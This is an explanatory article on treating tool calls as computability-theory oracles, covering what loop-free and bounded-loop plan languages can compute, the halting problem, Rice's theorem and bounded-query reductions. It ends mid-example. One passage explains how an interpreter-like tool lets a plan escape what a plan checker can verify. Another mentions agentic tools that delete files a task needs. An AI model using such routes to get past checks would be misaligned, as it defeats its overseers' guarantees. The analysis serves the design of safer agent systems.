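# Tool calls as oracles: what restricted plan languages can compute, and which guarantees survive

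## What does it mean to treat a tool as an oracle?

A restricted plan language is a small programming language that leaves out open-ended loops and recursion. A program in such a language, called a *plan*, stores values, branches on them and calls *tools*, which are programs outside the plan, such as a search engine, a database, a code runner or another AI model. Designers accept the restriction because it means that every plan ends, its text limits how many calls it can make, and a checker can inspect it before anything runs.

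The restriction applies to the plan's own steps, not to the tools it calls, so a plan that cannot loop may call a tool that can. Computability theory, the branch of mathematical logic that studies what machines can calculate, has had a concept for this since the 1930s. An *oracle* is an outside source that a program can query during a computation, however the source finds its answers. Treating a tool as an oracle means ignoring how it works and asking what a plan can compute given its answers. The results apply to a real system only to the extent that its tools behave like oracles, and often they don't.

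### Programs that end and programs that may not

The standard model of a computer in this field is the Turing machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* describes it as having finitely many internal states and an endless tape of squares, each holding one symbol. At each step, the current state and the symbol under the reading head determine which symbol the machine writes, whether it moves one square left or right, and which state it enters next. A function is *computable* if some Turing machine can work out its values, however much time and tape that takes. Most computer scientists accept the Church–Turing thesis that Turing machines can compute anything that any step-by-step method can, so for most purposes "Turing machine" and "program in an ordinary programming language" are interchangeable.

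A function is *total* if it has a value for every input, and *partial* if it may have no value for some inputs. A program that searches for the first even number above its input computes a total function. A program that searches for a whole number whose square equals its input computes a partial one, because on input 7 it searches forever.

A *universal program* takes the text of any program and an input, and does what that program would do on that input. Interpreters for everyday programming languages work this way. But a language in which every program ends cannot, under very mild conditions, contain an interpreter for itself. Suppose we number the language's programs and write u(i, x) for the result of running program i on input x. If the language could express u, it could also express d(x) = u(x, x) + 1, which only requires using an input twice and adding one. Then d would be a program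 in the language, with some number j. So d(j) = u(j, j) + 1 = d(j) + 1, which no number satisfies. If programs can run forever, there is no contradiction, because d(j) may be undefined. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* describes the same tradeoff, in which the partial computable functions include their own universal function but some of them are undefined on some inputs. A language that guarantees termination can therefore only get its interpreter from outside the language.

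The price of admitting programs that may not end is the *halting problem*: given a program and an input, decide whether the program ever stops on that input. No program can do this correctly in every case. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, give the usual argument in plain words. Suppose a procedure for deciding halting exists. Build a program q that takes a program p as input, uses the procedure to find out whether p halts when its input is p itself, and then does the opposite: q loops for ever if p would halt, and halts at once if p would not. Now run q on q. It halts if and only if it does not halt, so the procedure cannot exist. Textbooks usually credit this result to Alan Turing's paper of 1936, but Hamkins and Nenu point out that the paper never discusses halting. Stephen Kleene published the familiar argument in 1952, and the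 name "halting problem" first appeared in a book by Martin Davis in 1958. (They still think a qualified credit to Turing is fair, since Turing proved closely related problems undecidable and supplied most of the ideas.)

### Turing's oracle and Post's reductions

Turing introduced oracles a few years after that paper, in *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939). He supposed an oracle, some unspecified means of deciding whether a given function of a simple computable kind takes the value zero infinitely often. Whether infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two is a question of this sort. An ordinary machine follows a table that lists a move for every situation. Turing's new machine, the *o-machine*, has one internal state, o, for which the table has no entry. When the machine enters state o, the oracle answers the question written on the tape, and the machine continues in state p if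 the answer is yes and in state t if it is no. Turing said nothing more about the nature of the oracle except that it "cannot be a machine".

Such an oracle extends what machines can compute, but a limit remains. Turing asked whether an o-machine could determine, from the description of any o-machine, whether that machine prints the figures 0 and 1 forever. If one could, then another o-machine could list all the machines that do and print, for each n, the opposite of the nth machine's nth figure. This second machine also prints forever, so it appears in its own list at some place K, and its Kth figure would have to differ from itself, which is impossible. Similarly, no o-machine with a given oracle can decide which o-machines with that oracle halt.

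Turing's idea of an oracle took up about a page, and researchers mostly ignored it for five years, according to Soare (2008), *The Interplay Between Computability and Incomputability*. Emil Post turned it into a relation between problems in *Recursively Enumerable Sets of Positive Integers and Their Decision Problems* (1944). Given two sets of whole numbers, S and R, Post considered a machine that tries to determine whether n is in S and from time to time queries whether some number m is in R. If the machine would always reach the correct conclusion, provided that it received the correct answer to each query, then it reduces the problem of S to the problem of R. Post called this Turing reducibility. He found Turing's talk of an oracle picturesque, and thought the plain "if" of mathematics was a better basis for a theory. The general subject is now called *relative computability*, the study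 of what a machine can compute if it can query a given oracle.

Soare thinks oracle machines are a more important model than ordinary Turing machines because of how people use computers, and that textbooks have the emphasis wrong. A computer with no outside connection is a giant calculator, useful for little besides computing digits of π. Most programs people run fetch information from a disk or the web and then process it. Soare considers the web an oracle, too large or inconvenient to build into the program.

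This stretches Turing's definition considerably, because the web consists of machines and Turing's oracle could not be a machine. Soare guesses that Turing ruled machines out because anyone could build one into the program itself. The lecture notes *Oracles and relativization* (Mayr, 2023) also record the standard result that whatever a Turing machine computes with a computable oracle, some Turing machine computes alone. So a computable web service doesn't extend what a laptop can compute in principle, even if it is indispensable in practice. But a plan in a restricted language is far weaker than a Turing machine, so an ordinary computable tool can let it compute functions it otherwise couldn't.

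### A small plan language

A small language is enough to show this. Its values are strings of text, with numbers written as digits. An expression e is either a constant, such as "lost", or a variable. A plan consists of these steps:

```
x := e                                store a value
x := call T(e1, ..., ek)              call tool T, store its answer
if e1 = e2 then { ... } else { ... }  branch on equality
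return e                              stop with this result
```

Every path through the text ends in a return. A plan built from these steps alone is a *loop-free plan*. Each call in its text runs at most once, so the text caps the number of calls. A *bounded-loop plan* may also use one further step:

```
repeat e times { ... }
```

The plan reads e once, before the first round, and nothing inside the braces can change the count. If e is not a whole number, the loop runs zero rounds. The count must exist before the loop starts, but not necessarily before the plan starts, because a tool call earlier in the plan may supply it.

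Without tools, the loop-free language can compute almost nothing. A plan with a single input x can only copy x and compare it with the finitely many constants in the plan's text. All inputs that match none of those constants follow the same path, so on all but finitely many inputs, the plan either always returns the same constant or always returns x. No such plan can tell even numbers from odd ones. With a tool that tests whether a number is even, a two-line plan can do it, although the tool is computable and would not extend what a Turing machine can compute.

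Here is a plan with two tools. `find_order` takes a customer's name and returns an order number, or "none". `status` takes an order number and returns a word describing where the parcel is.

```
o := call find_order(customer)
if o = "none" then { return "no order" }
else {
  s := call status(o)
  if s = "lost" then { return "refund" }
  else { return "wait" }
}
```

A *request-response tree* is a picture of everything a plan might do. Each node is a tool call, each branch a possible answer, and each leaf a result. For a customer named Ada, the tree looks like this:

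```
find_order("Ada")
|-- "none" --> return "no order"
|-- "A17"  --> status("A17")
|              |-- "lost"       --> return "refund"
|              `-- other answer --> return "wait"
|-- "B40"  --> status("B40")
|              |-- "lost"       --> return "refund"
|              `-- other answer --> return "wait"
`-- ...        (one branch for each further answer)
```

We can draw the tree from the plan and its input alone, without knowing what the tools will answer. When the plan runs with actual tools, their answers select one path from the root to a leaf, and the calls along that path are the *trace* of the run. The tree above is infinitely wide, since `find_order` might return any string, but it is only two calls deep.

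This is a tree and not a list because, as Post had already described, the next question in a Turing reduction generally depends on the answers so far. In a more limited kind of reduction, by *truth tables*, the machine works out every question from n alone. The example plan is of the first kind, because the argument of `status` is whatever `find_order` returned. Post also observed that a machine can ask only finitely many questions in finite time. Soare states as a theorem that a computation that ends has therefore used only a finite part of its oracle, and that any other oracle that agrees on that part leads to the same result. Suppose `find_order` returns A17 for Ada. Replacing `status` with a different tool that gives the same answer for A17 then leaves Ada's result unchanged, whatever the new tool does with other orders.

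Oracle machines in general also have request-response trees, but a path in those trees can be arbitrarily long, and some may never end. The text of a loop-free plan limits the depth of its tree in advance for all possible answers, including wrong ones.

### AI systems as oracle machines

*Modeling Tool Use in Transformers via Computation Oracles* (Tiwari, Nalli and Deshpande, 2026) analyses a transformer's function calls as oracle calls. Transformers are the type of neural network behind current language models. The paper, a workshop poster at the machine-learning conference ICLR, shows that tool use is strictly more powerful, under similar resource bounds, than *log-depth* transformers, whose number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input's length.

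Their other main result is closer to the plan language. Suppose an oracle answers only threshold questions, such as "does this problem have a solution worth at least k?". A caller can still find the best achievable value by binary search, asking about the middle of the range, discarding half, and repeating. A range of a million values takes about twenty questions. Tiwari and colleagues show that a transformer of constant depth can carry out all the logic between one question and the next. So a very limited controller with a strong oracle can solve a problem that the controller presumably could not solve alone, and a plan with tools is in the same situation. The number of questions grows with the range, so a single loop-free plan could search only ranges up to some fixed size. A bounded-loop plan with a tool for the arithmetic would have no such limit.

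An earlier proposal had more practical aims. In 2024 Jie Wang, a computer scientist at the University of Massachusetts Lowell, introduced *LLM-oracle machines*, in which a large language model replaces the oracle. *AI-Oracle Machines for Intelligent Computing* (Wang, 2024) then extended the idea to any collection of AI models. The machine receives a task and, usually, some reference files that it treats as true. It breaks the task into queries, forms each one with conventional algorithms, and checks the answers against the reference files before continuing. In one application, such a machine consulted several fine-tuned models to estimate the school grade an article suits. It was right more than 65 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for the best previous method. The paper proposes a way to build systems but proves nothing about what they can compute. One difficulty is that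 Wang describes a classical oracle as a source of correct answers, then replaces it with models whose answers aren't guaranteed to be correct.

### Five assumptions that real tools can break

The classical theory assumes five things about an oracle, one of which is correctness. The most basic assumption is that an oracle always answers. The textbook definition of an oracle is a set or a total function, so a call cannot hang. A *total tool* shares this property. A *partial tool* may never return on some calls, so even a plan without loops can wait forever. A call may hang because of a fault, such as a dead server, or because of the tool's design. A *universal interpreter* runs any program it receives and returns the result if the program halts, so it never returns on a program that doesn't halt.

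The theory also lets an oracle answer in a single step. Mayr compares two definitions. In one, the machine writes down its question, enters a query state, and has the answer one step later. In the other, the oracle is a long read-only tape of zeros and ones, and the machine needs roughly x steps to reach the entry for x. Both definitions make exactly the same functions computable and differ only in running time. Counting each answer as one step therefore doesn't affect what a plan can compute, but it is quite misleading as a guide to the time or tokens the plan will use. Tokens are the pieces of text that language models process and providers charge for. *Computing with Agentic Oracles* (Wang, 2026) separates the tokens that pass between caller and oracle from those the oracle uses internally, which the caller cannot see. Two calls of similar length can differ enormously in internal tokens,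 because one may trigger a quick lookup and the other a long search with repairs and checks.

Every tool that gives a definite, repeatable answer to each call is a correct oracle for the function it actually computes. If `status` reports the wrong city for every parcel, theorems about oracles still apply to the plan, but they no longer connect its result to where the parcels are. Post used this possibility in a 1944 proof, where he deliberately gave a reduction wrong answers and examined what it did. He expected the machine either to carry on from the wrong answer or to stop working. If the machine can loop, a false answer may also send it into a computation that never ends. False answers can make a loop-free plan's result false, but they cannot make the plan itself run forever.

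An oracle also gives the same answer whenever it gets the same question. Many tools depend on more than their argument. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025), a study of tool use in another family of neural networks, formally defines a tool oracle with a memory, and the same command can produce different observations when the memory differs. Soare's own example of real-world oracle computing is a trader whose fixed program consults market prices that change every minute. Those prices are a sequence of oracles, one for each moment. Answers may also vary at random, as they do for the *stochastic oracles* in Wang's *Computing with Stochastic Oracles in AI-Augmented Computation* (2026). Wang distinguishes oracles that draw a fresh response on every call from oracles that store the first response to each question and reuse it. The stored version is an ordinary function again once the responses exist,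 although nobody can say beforehand which function it will be.

Lastly, a classical oracle cannot start new computation, and consulting it changes nothing. Wang's *agentic oracles* can do much more. Before responding, such an oracle may split the task into parts, call models and tools of its own, edit files, and revise its approach, while the caller sees only the final response. The theory can ignore this hidden work if it only produces the answer, since the definition of an oracle disregards how answers are produced, but not if the work has other effects. For example, an agentic oracle may delete a file that a later step needs. Wang uses the term *goal loss* for actions after which the task is no longer achievable unless the system can return to an earlier state. A tool might also call the program that runs plans and give it a new plan. The text of the first plan would still limit the number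 of calls that plan makes, but not how much computation those calls start.

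## What can a loop-free plan compute with one call to an interpreter?

A loop-free plan with no tools cannot even tell odd numbers from even ones. If it may call a universal interpreter once, it can compute anything that any program can compute. If `run` is the interpreter, and takes a program text p and an input x, the whole plan is two lines long:

```
y := call run("...", x)      the text of p goes between the quotes
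return y
```

For short, call this plan "return run(p, x)".

### One call is enough

For every partial computable function f, there is a program text p such that the plan `return run(p, x)` computes f. To prove this, let p be the text of any program that computes f. Since p is a string, it can appear in the plan as a constant. If f has a value at x, then p halts on x with that value, `run` returns it, and so does the plan. If f has no value at x, then p runs forever, so the call never returns and the plan is also undefined at x.

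This plan has no branches, and only the constant changes from one function to the next. Kleene, in *Recursive Predicates and Quantifiers*, a paper of 1943, wrote the same fact as a formula:

φ(x) ≃ Φ(e, x)

Here Φ is one fixed partial computable function, e is a number that encodes a definition of φ, and ≃ means the two sides are either both undefined or both defined and equal. In the plan, `run` corresponds to Φ and the program text corresponds to e.

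The theorem guarantees that a suitable text exists, but not that anyone can find it. Hoffman's *Computability for the Mathematical* gives the example of a function that returns 1 on every input if Goldbach's conjecture (every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) is true, and 0 on every input if it is false. The function is constant either way, so a trivial program computes it, but someone who doesn't know whether the conjecture is true doesn't know which program.

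The text p doesn't have to be in the plan either. If p is a second input, or if an earlier tool call returns it, a single fixed plan can compute any computable function, depending on p. Someone who reads the plan in advance therefore learns nothing about which function it will compute.

No implementation of `run` can always return, by the same diagonal argument that shows a language of terminating programs cannot contain its own interpreter.

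An interpreter for a smaller language, however, can always return. The *primitive recursive* functions are those that a program can compute by adding one, copying values, and using loops whose number of rounds is fixed before they start. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that the universal function for this class is computable and total, although it is not itself primitive recursive. So a tool that accepts only bounded-loop programs answers every call. A plan that passes it a constant program can compute only primitive recursive functions, but it loses surprisingly little, since these include virtually every function that comes up in mathematics outside logic and computability theory. Some of them still grow far too fast for anyone to compute their values in practice.

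### Computable tools cannot take a plan further

The converse sets a ceiling. If every tool is computable, then the plan and its tools together compute only a partial computable function. The proof replaces the whole arrangement with one machine. A plan's text names finitely many tools, and each of them has a program, so we can build a machine that contains the plan and all of those programs. It works through the plan line by line:

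- To store a value, it copies a string.
- To branch, it compares two strings and follows the branch that the plan would follow.
- To carry out a call, it runs that tool's program on the arguments, waits for the answer, and stores it.
- To carry out a bounded loop, it keeps a counter.

If a tool never returns, the machine hangs at the same point as the plan. Otherwise, the machine ends with the plan's result. It must not run the branch that the plan skips, because a call there might hang even though the plan would finish.

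Kleene proved the corresponding fact that combining partial computable functions by substitution, primitive recursion or open-ended search always yields another partial computable function. Together, the two directions show that loop-free plans with `run` compute exactly the partial computable functions. Further computable tools, bounded loops or extra calls may make plans shorter or faster, but they add no new functions. For other tools, the number of calls matters a great deal. The argument for the upper bound applies only when each tool computes a function of its arguments. A thermometer doesn't, so the bound doesn't cover plans that read one.

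Adding recursion to a loop-free plan language lets it compute the same functions as adding an interpreter to its tools. *On the Church-Turing Thesis and Relative Recursion* (Moschovakis, 2014) studies expressions built from variables, some given functions and "if ... then ... else". These are in effect loop-free plans written on one line, and the given functions, which may be partial, are the tools. If the only tools are zero, equality and adding one, then on all large enough inputs such an expression either returns a constant or adds a fixed number to its input. If definitions may also refer to themselves, the same three tools are enough to define every Turing-computable function.

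### The search inside the call

Kleene's *normal form theorem*, which he first proved in 1936, identifies what the interpreter contributes. Every computation, however complicated, consists of simple steps around a single open-ended search:

f(x) ≃ U(μy T(e, x, y))

The symbol μy means "the least y such that". T(e, x, y) is true when the number y encodes a complete record of program e halting on input x, and U(y) is the result that the record ends with. Written as a program, the formula is:

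```
y := 0
while T(e, x, y) is false { y := y + 1 }
return U(y)
```

The Open Logic Project calls the full proof involved but its basic idea simple: if a program halts, we can write its computation down as a finite record, encode the record as a number, and check it. For example, one program tries whole numbers in turn until it finds one whose square equals its input. On input 9 it tries 0, 1, 2 and 3, and stops. Some number encodes the record of those four trials. The loop counts upwards, checking each number, until it reaches one that encodes a correct and complete record, and U reads off the answer, 3. On input 7 the program never stops, so no complete record exists and the loop counts forever.

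Neither T nor U needs an open-ended loop. A record has a definite length, so a procedure that checks it line by line knows how many rounds it needs before it starts. Both are primitive recursive. They are also the same for every function f, and only the number e changes. (Kleene's own version used systems of equations instead of machines, and his records were formal derivations of an equation that gives the function's value.)

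*On the Kleene normal form* (Matos, 2014) restates the theorem for programmers: any computable function has a program that consists of code without while-loops, then one while-loop with no others inside it, then more code without while-loops. A program with forty nested while-loops therefore has an equivalent with only one. The equivalent is extremely slow if it searches through all possible records in order. Practical interpreters construct the record one step at a time, but both methods compute the same function.

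The theorem shows that restricted plans lack only unbounded search. Hoffman describes a small language of assignments and while-loops that computes exactly the partial computable functions, and a simple restriction on the loops that limits it to the primitive recursive functions. Like the restricted language, a bounded-loop plan with a tool that adds one can compute T and U, but it cannot search for y without a limit set in advance. A call to `run` does the search and computes T and U as well. But the plan would need only a tool that returns the least y for which T(e, x, y) holds, since it could apply U itself. So the plan's power depends on whether a tool will search without limit for something that satisfies a condition the caller chooses, and such a tool need not look like an interpreter.

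Open-ended search also adds functions that are defined on every input, such as the universal function for the primitive recursive functions. Forbidding it therefore excludes some programs that always stop.

Many AI agents have the loop outside the tools instead. Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, prove that a single transformer with fixed parameters and finite numerical precision is not *Turing complete*, meaning that it cannot compute everything a Turing machine can. Even when it writes out its reasoning, it cannot evaluate arithmetic expressions of unlimited length. They then build a Turing-complete agent from two such transformers, a memory, and a few simple tools that need only linear time. In each round, the agent carries out one step of a Turing machine and updates the memory, repeating until it reaches the halting state. The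 tools can be weak because the number of rounds has no limit.

Qiao and colleagues also tried this on 1,300 arithmetic expressions with up to 30 operators. For three language models, they compared answering in one go with an agent that did one operation per round. At 30 operators, the agents scored 18 to 35 percentage points higher. On short expressions they sometimes did no better or did worse, because every extra round is another chance to make a mistake.

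### Running a program and knowing whether it stops

An interpreter is easy to confuse with an oracle for the halting problem, because both take a program and an input. Anyone can build the interpreter `run`, but it must sometimes hang. The oracle is a tool `halts(p, x)` that always answers, returning "yes" if p halts on x and "no" if it doesn't, and nobody can build it.

Calling `run` and waiting gives the answer to `halts` only when p halts. If the call returns, the answer is "yes", but if it has not returned after a day, p may run forever or may need another minute. Hoffman compares this to calling out in a house that may be empty to ask whether your partner is still there. His mathematical example is a program that takes a number n and scans the decimal digits of π for n written n times in a row, which for n = 12 is a string of 24 digits. If the string occurs, the program eventually finds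 it, but if it doesn't occur, the program can't establish that by scanning.

Post's 1944 work also rules out building the missing half as a separate tool, which would return if p runs forever on x and hang if p halts. If we had such a tool, we could start it and `run` at the same time. Exactly one of them would return, and we could tell whether p halts by seeing which one did.

In ordinary computability theory `halts` is the stronger of the two, since a Turing machine can already do everything `run` does. For loop-free plans this isn't so. A plan whose only tool is `halts` can return its input, one of its own constants, or "yes" or "no", and nothing else. It can't add one to a number. But a plan with both tools can do more than any program:

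```
h := call halts(p, x)
if h = "yes" then {
  y := call run(p, x)
  return y
}
else { return "never halts" }
```

This plan always ends, because it calls `run` only when p halts. Let p be the program that treats its input as a program text, runs that program on its own text, and returns "halted" if it finishes. The plan then determines, for every program, whether it halts on its own text, which no program can do. This doesn't contradict the converse theorem, which covers only computable tools.

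### What a checker can no longer decide

If a plan with one input is loop-free and uses no tools, it is easy to check whether it can ever return "refund" by running it on each constant in its text, the word "refund", and one other string, which stands for all remaining inputs.

One call to `run` makes even termination undecidable. Suppose a checker could decide, for any loop-free plan that uses `run` and any input, whether the plan finishes. To find out whether some program p, which may contain loops, halts on x, we would paste p into the loop-free plan "return run(p, x)" and give the checker that plan with input x. This would solve the halting problem, so no such checker exists.

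Real computers have finite memory, so in principle a checker could decide whether a deterministic program halts by watching it until it either stops or returns to an earlier state, after which it would repeat forever. But a memory of n bits has 2ⁿ possible states, so one kilobyte, or 8,192 bits, has 2⁸¹⁹², more than any checker could ever get through.

Questions about results fare no better. Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved what is now called Rice's theorem. Call a property of computable functions *nontrivial* if some of them have it and others don't. Then no program can decide, from the text of an arbitrary program, whether the function it computes has the property. (Rice worked with the sets of values that functions produce. The version for functions is the usual one today.)

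The proof is easy to follow for the "refund" question. Take any program p and input w, and write a new program g:

```
run p on w and ignore the result
return "refund"
```

The plan "return run(g, x)" returns "refund" on every input if p halts on w, and never returns otherwise. A checker that could tell whether the plan ever returns "refund" could therefore tell whether p halts on w. The same argument works for other nontrivial properties if we replace g's second line with a suitable program. If the function that is undefined everywhere has the property, we use a program for some function that lacks it; otherwise, we use a program for one that has it.

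The same difficulty affects which tools a plan calls. In the following plan, whether the second call ever happens depends entirely on p:

```
y := call run(p, x)
if y = "go" then {
  z := call delete_file(x)
  return "deleted"
}
else { return "kept" }
```

A checker can tell from the text that the plan calls `delete_file` at most once, and only after `run` has returned, but it cannot in general tell whether that call will happen. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) extends Rice's theorem from the final results of programs to the full interaction histories of AI agents. If a computable agent's interaction with its environment finishes, the task and a source of randomness determine its history. The agent therefore corresponds to a partial computable function from tasks and random choices to histories, and any nontrivial property of that behaviour is undecidable.

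Rice showed that the situation is just as bad for functions that are defined everywhere, even primitive recursive ones, so programs that hang are not the only cause. For example, a program can take a number n, run p for n steps on some fixed input, and return "refund" if p has halted by then and "wait" if it hasn't. This program always halts, but deciding whether it returns "refund" for some n is the halting problem. So an interpreter that accepts only bounded-loop programs lets us find out what a plan does on one particular input by running it, but it doesn't make questions about all inputs decidable.

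These results rule out a general method, but Rice noted that special methods would exist for particular functions, and in practice such methods work fairly well. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (2026) tested frontier reasoning models on the termination tasks of SV-COMP, a competition for software-verification tools. The models predicted whether a program terminates almost as well as specialised analysers did. They were much worse at producing a valid proof, and they did worse on longer programs. A plan checker could consult such a model, but a prediction that is usually right is weaker than the guarantee designers wanted from a restricted language.

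Rice's theorem also applies only to what programs compute, so a checker can still settle questions about a plan's text by inspection. For example, it can reject every plan that mentions `run`. This would reject many harmless plans too, as checks that never let a bad plan through usually do. *SPA* (2026), a system for securing AI agents, has a plan language that excludes arbitrary computation from conditions and from the arguments of tool calls, so that a checker can decide whether a plan is safe without running it. The exclusion applies to the text of the plan. If an interpreter were among the tools, a plan could do the excluded computation by calling it, and the checker would have to rely on whatever someone had declared about that tool.

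*Soteria* (2026) shows what such a declaration may look like. It gives each tool a precondition, which must hold before the call, and a postcondition, which holds afterwards, and uses them to verify that every possible execution of a plan complies with a policy. For an order-status tool, a useful postcondition might list the five words it can return. `run` has no comparable list, because every string is the output of some program. One could truthfully declare that `run` returns whatever p returns on x, but Rice's theorem again limits what a verifier can deduce from that.

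### Universal tools under other names

Interpreters often have less obvious names than `run`, which makes all of this harder to take into account. A shell, the program that carries out typed commands, is an interpreter. *Surprisingly Turing-Complete*, a catalogue of unexpectedly universal systems, includes some extensions of the database language SQL, such as recursive queries, which refer to their own results. It also warns that configuration formats and template languages usually become Turing-complete at some point. The signs it lists include repeated search-and-replace, scripting interfaces, and operations whose running time is hard to predict in advance. Language models that can execute code are a further case. In *RunAgent* (2026), which executes plans written in ordinary language, a step may call a registered tool, generate and execute Python code, or get a direct answer from the model,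 and an unlabelled step doesn't show which of these will happen. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) gives a formal model of an agent that evaluates a model's reply as a program in a Turing-complete language. The evaluation may halt, reach another call to the model, or go on forever without doing either. A tool with a harmless name such as `ask_model` may work like this inside, and it is then a universal interpreter to the extent that the model writes the programs its caller describes.

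## How does the number of calls limit what a plan can compute?

With one call to `run`, a loop-free plan can compute every computable function, but not every function that a program could compute with the help of the plan's other tools. A plan can compute what a tool computes by calling it and returning the answer. But it may not be able to compute everything that is computable *relative* to the tool, because a Turing machine with an oracle can query the oracle as many times as it needs before it stops, whereas the text of a loop-free plan limits the number of calls.

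### Adding up a file

Suppose a tool `read_line` takes a whole number i and returns line i of a file, or "end" if the file has fewer than i lines. Each line holds a whole number, and we want the total. A program with an ordinary loop reads lines until it gets "end", adding as it goes.

A loop-free plan whose text allows at most k calls to `read_line` can't compute the total of a file with more than k lines. If every line of such a file is 0, the plan reads at most k lines and misses at least one, say line j. If line j is then changed to 1, every call still returns what it returned before, so the plan follows the same path to the same result. But the total has gone from 0 to 1, so the plan is wrong about at least one of the two files.

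The proof still works if the plan knows the number of lines, which is the same in both files. It also works if the plan has any other tools whose answers don't depend on the file, including `run` and even the halting oracle `halts`. `run` can add up any numbers it receives, but the plan has only k lines to give it.

Some questions about a file need far fewer calls than it has lines. If the lines were names in alphabetical order, a plan could binary search for a name among 1,048,575 lines with 20 calls. A total depends on every line, so a plan can't reduce the number of calls by choosing which lines to read.

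The limit also depends on how much one answer can contain. If a tool `read_file` returns the whole text, a plan needs one call to fetch the file and one call to `run` to add up its contents. This works because a file is finite, but no single answer could contain a halting oracle's answers to every possible query.

A bounded-loop plan can add up a file of any length if a tool reports the number of lines first:

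```
n := call count_lines()
i := "0"
t := "0"
repeat n times {
  i := call add(i, "1")
  v := call read_line(i)
  t := call add(t, v)
}
return t
```

### An interpreter that can use the other tools

The interpreter `run` executes programs that have no tools of their own. Suppose another interpreter, `run_with_tools`, also accepts programs that call `read_line`. Then a loop-free plan can add up any file with one call:

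```
t := call run_with_tools("...", x)      the text of the adding program goes between the quotes
return t
```

The plan's text still allows only one call, but the program inside that call reads as many lines as the file has. Changing the constant gives every partial function computable relative to the tools. The proof is the same as for `run`, with oracle programs in place of ordinary ones. Cenzer and Remmel (2017), in *Effectively Closed Sets*, write Φₑ(m, A) for the result of program e on input m with oracle A. The plain interpreter can evaluate Φₑ(m, A) only for programs that never query A.

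Two code runners with identical descriptions may therefore differ greatly in what they add to a plan. The cap on calls to the other tools still holds if the code runs in isolation, but if the code can call those tools itself, the cap limits only the calls made by the plan's own steps.

### Kinds of reduction as shapes of plan

Computability theory has several levels between one call and unlimited calls. Downey, Ng and Solomon describe them in *Minimal Weak Truth Table Degrees and Computably Enumerable Turing Degrees* as ways of varying access to the oracle. To translate them into plans, let A be a set of whole numbers, and let the tool `in_A` return "yes" if a given number belongs to A and "no" otherwise. The plan must decide whether its input n belongs to another set, B. It may use `run` for ordinary computation, but only calls to `in_A` are counted.

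| Reduction | What the plan may ask | What it does with the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Many-one | One question, computed from n | Returns the answer unchanged |
| Bounded truth-table | A fixed number of questions, all computed from n before the first call | Looks up the result in a table that covers every pattern of answers |
| Truth-table | A list of questions computed from n, of any finite length | Looks up the result in such a table |
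| Weak truth-table | Any questions about numbers below a limit computed from n | Any computation, which may run forever if an answer is false |
| Turing | Any questions, in any number | Any computation, which may run forever if an answer is false |

The argument for Rice's theorem used a many-one reduction, which turned each halting question into one question about "refund" and kept the answer. The lecture notes *Reducibility* call the definition of many-one reduction awkward and ask why a plan should get only one use of the oracle. A many-one reduction also can't reverse the oracle's answer. Cenzer and Remmel note that if B is many-one reducible to A and a program can list the members of A, then a program can list the members of B too. A program can list the programs that halt but not the programs that never halt, so the second set is not many-one reducible to the first. But a plan can decide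 whether a program is in the second set by calling `halts` once and swapping "yes" and "no".

Post introduced truth tables to allow for such cases. A plan that asks one question can return the answer, reverse it, or ignore it and always return "yes" or always return "no", which makes four possible tables. With v questions there are 2^v patterns of answers, so there are 2^(2^v) tables, or 256 for three questions. In a bounded truth-table reduction, as the Encyclopedia of Mathematics defines it in *Truth-table reducibility*, the number of questions must not depend on the input.

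A loop-free plan has a fixed cap too, but it may choose later questions based on earlier answers. With yes/no answers, it can still compute only what bounded truth tables can, provided that its other computation always ends. Three successive calls have a request-response tree with at most 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 nodes, so a plan could ask all seven questions at the start and then use the answers to follow the right path. Gasarch's *Gems in the Field of Bounded Queries* gives the general rule that 2^k − 1 simultaneous questions can replace k successive ones. The customer-order plan can't be converted this way because `find_order` might return any string, so no finite list covers everything the plan might ask `status`.

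Truth-table reductions with no fixed cap on the number of questions correspond to bounded-loop plans that work out a list of questions and then ask them. Post constructed a case where the list has to grow. A number n is in his set C exactly when every number from 2^n + 1 to 2^(n+1) is in another set, S. That range contains eight numbers for n = 3 and 1,024 for n = 10. He proved that no bounded truth-table reduction from C to S exists. So no loop-free plan that ends on every pattern of answers can decide C by asking about S, however many calls its text contains.

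A weak truth-table reduction first computes a limit from n and may then ask only about numbers up to that limit. These are finite in number, so the plan could ask about all of them at once. After a false answer, a truth table still gives some result, but the computation in a weak truth-table reduction may never end. This freedom adds power. Gasarch describes an oracle and a problem for which one question is enough if a false answer may cause an endless computation, but no fixed number is enough if the computation must always end. *Strong reducibilities* (Odifreddi, 1981) cites a related result by Alistair Lachlan. For some sets, every set a program can list reduces to them by weak truth tables, but not all of those listable sets reduce to them by truth tables.

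Turing reductions drop the limit on which queries a plan may make, and an example from algebra needs this freedom. Take a field (a number system with the usual four operations) whose arithmetic a program can do. Suppose a tool can determine whether a polynomial factors into polynomials of lower degree, and we want to know whether a polynomial p of degree 4 has a root. If p doesn't factor, it has no root. If it does, we search through pairs of lower-degree polynomials until we find two whose product is p. If one has degree 1, p has a root. Otherwise both have degree 2, and p has a root exactly if at least one of them factors, which we can check with two more calls.

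That takes at most three calls, but the plan can't name the last two polynomials until the search finds them. A false "yes" to the first question would make the search endless. For higher degrees, the same method needs fewer calls than twice the degree of p. Yet Downey and colleagues report that Steiner constructed a field with no weak truth-table reduction from roots to factoring. In that field, no program can calculate from p alone a limit on which polynomials the method will ask about. So a low cap on the number of calls doesn't guarantee that the calls can be predicted. Bounding the questions doesn't guarantee a truth table either, since Anil Nerode showed that truth-table reductions are exactly the Turing reductions that end whatever the oracle answers.

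### Settling seven halting questions with three calls

A plan that can choose each question after seeing the last answer sometimes needs far fewer calls than there are facts to find out. *Terse, Superterse, and Verbose Sets* (Beigel, Gasarch and colleagues, 1993) studies when this happens. In its main example, the halting oracle, n successive calls settle 2^n − 1 halting questions, so ten calls settle 1,023.

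Let x be a list of seven programs. We want to know which of them halt, and the obvious method calls `halts` seven times. The shorter method begins by finding out how many of them halt. "Do at least four halt?" is itself a halting question. We write a program that takes the list, runs all seven programs side by side, one step of each at a time, and halts once four of them have halted. Calling `halts` on this program and x gives the answer. Similar programs handle the other thresholds, and binary search finds the count:

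```
at least 4?
|-- yes: at least 6?
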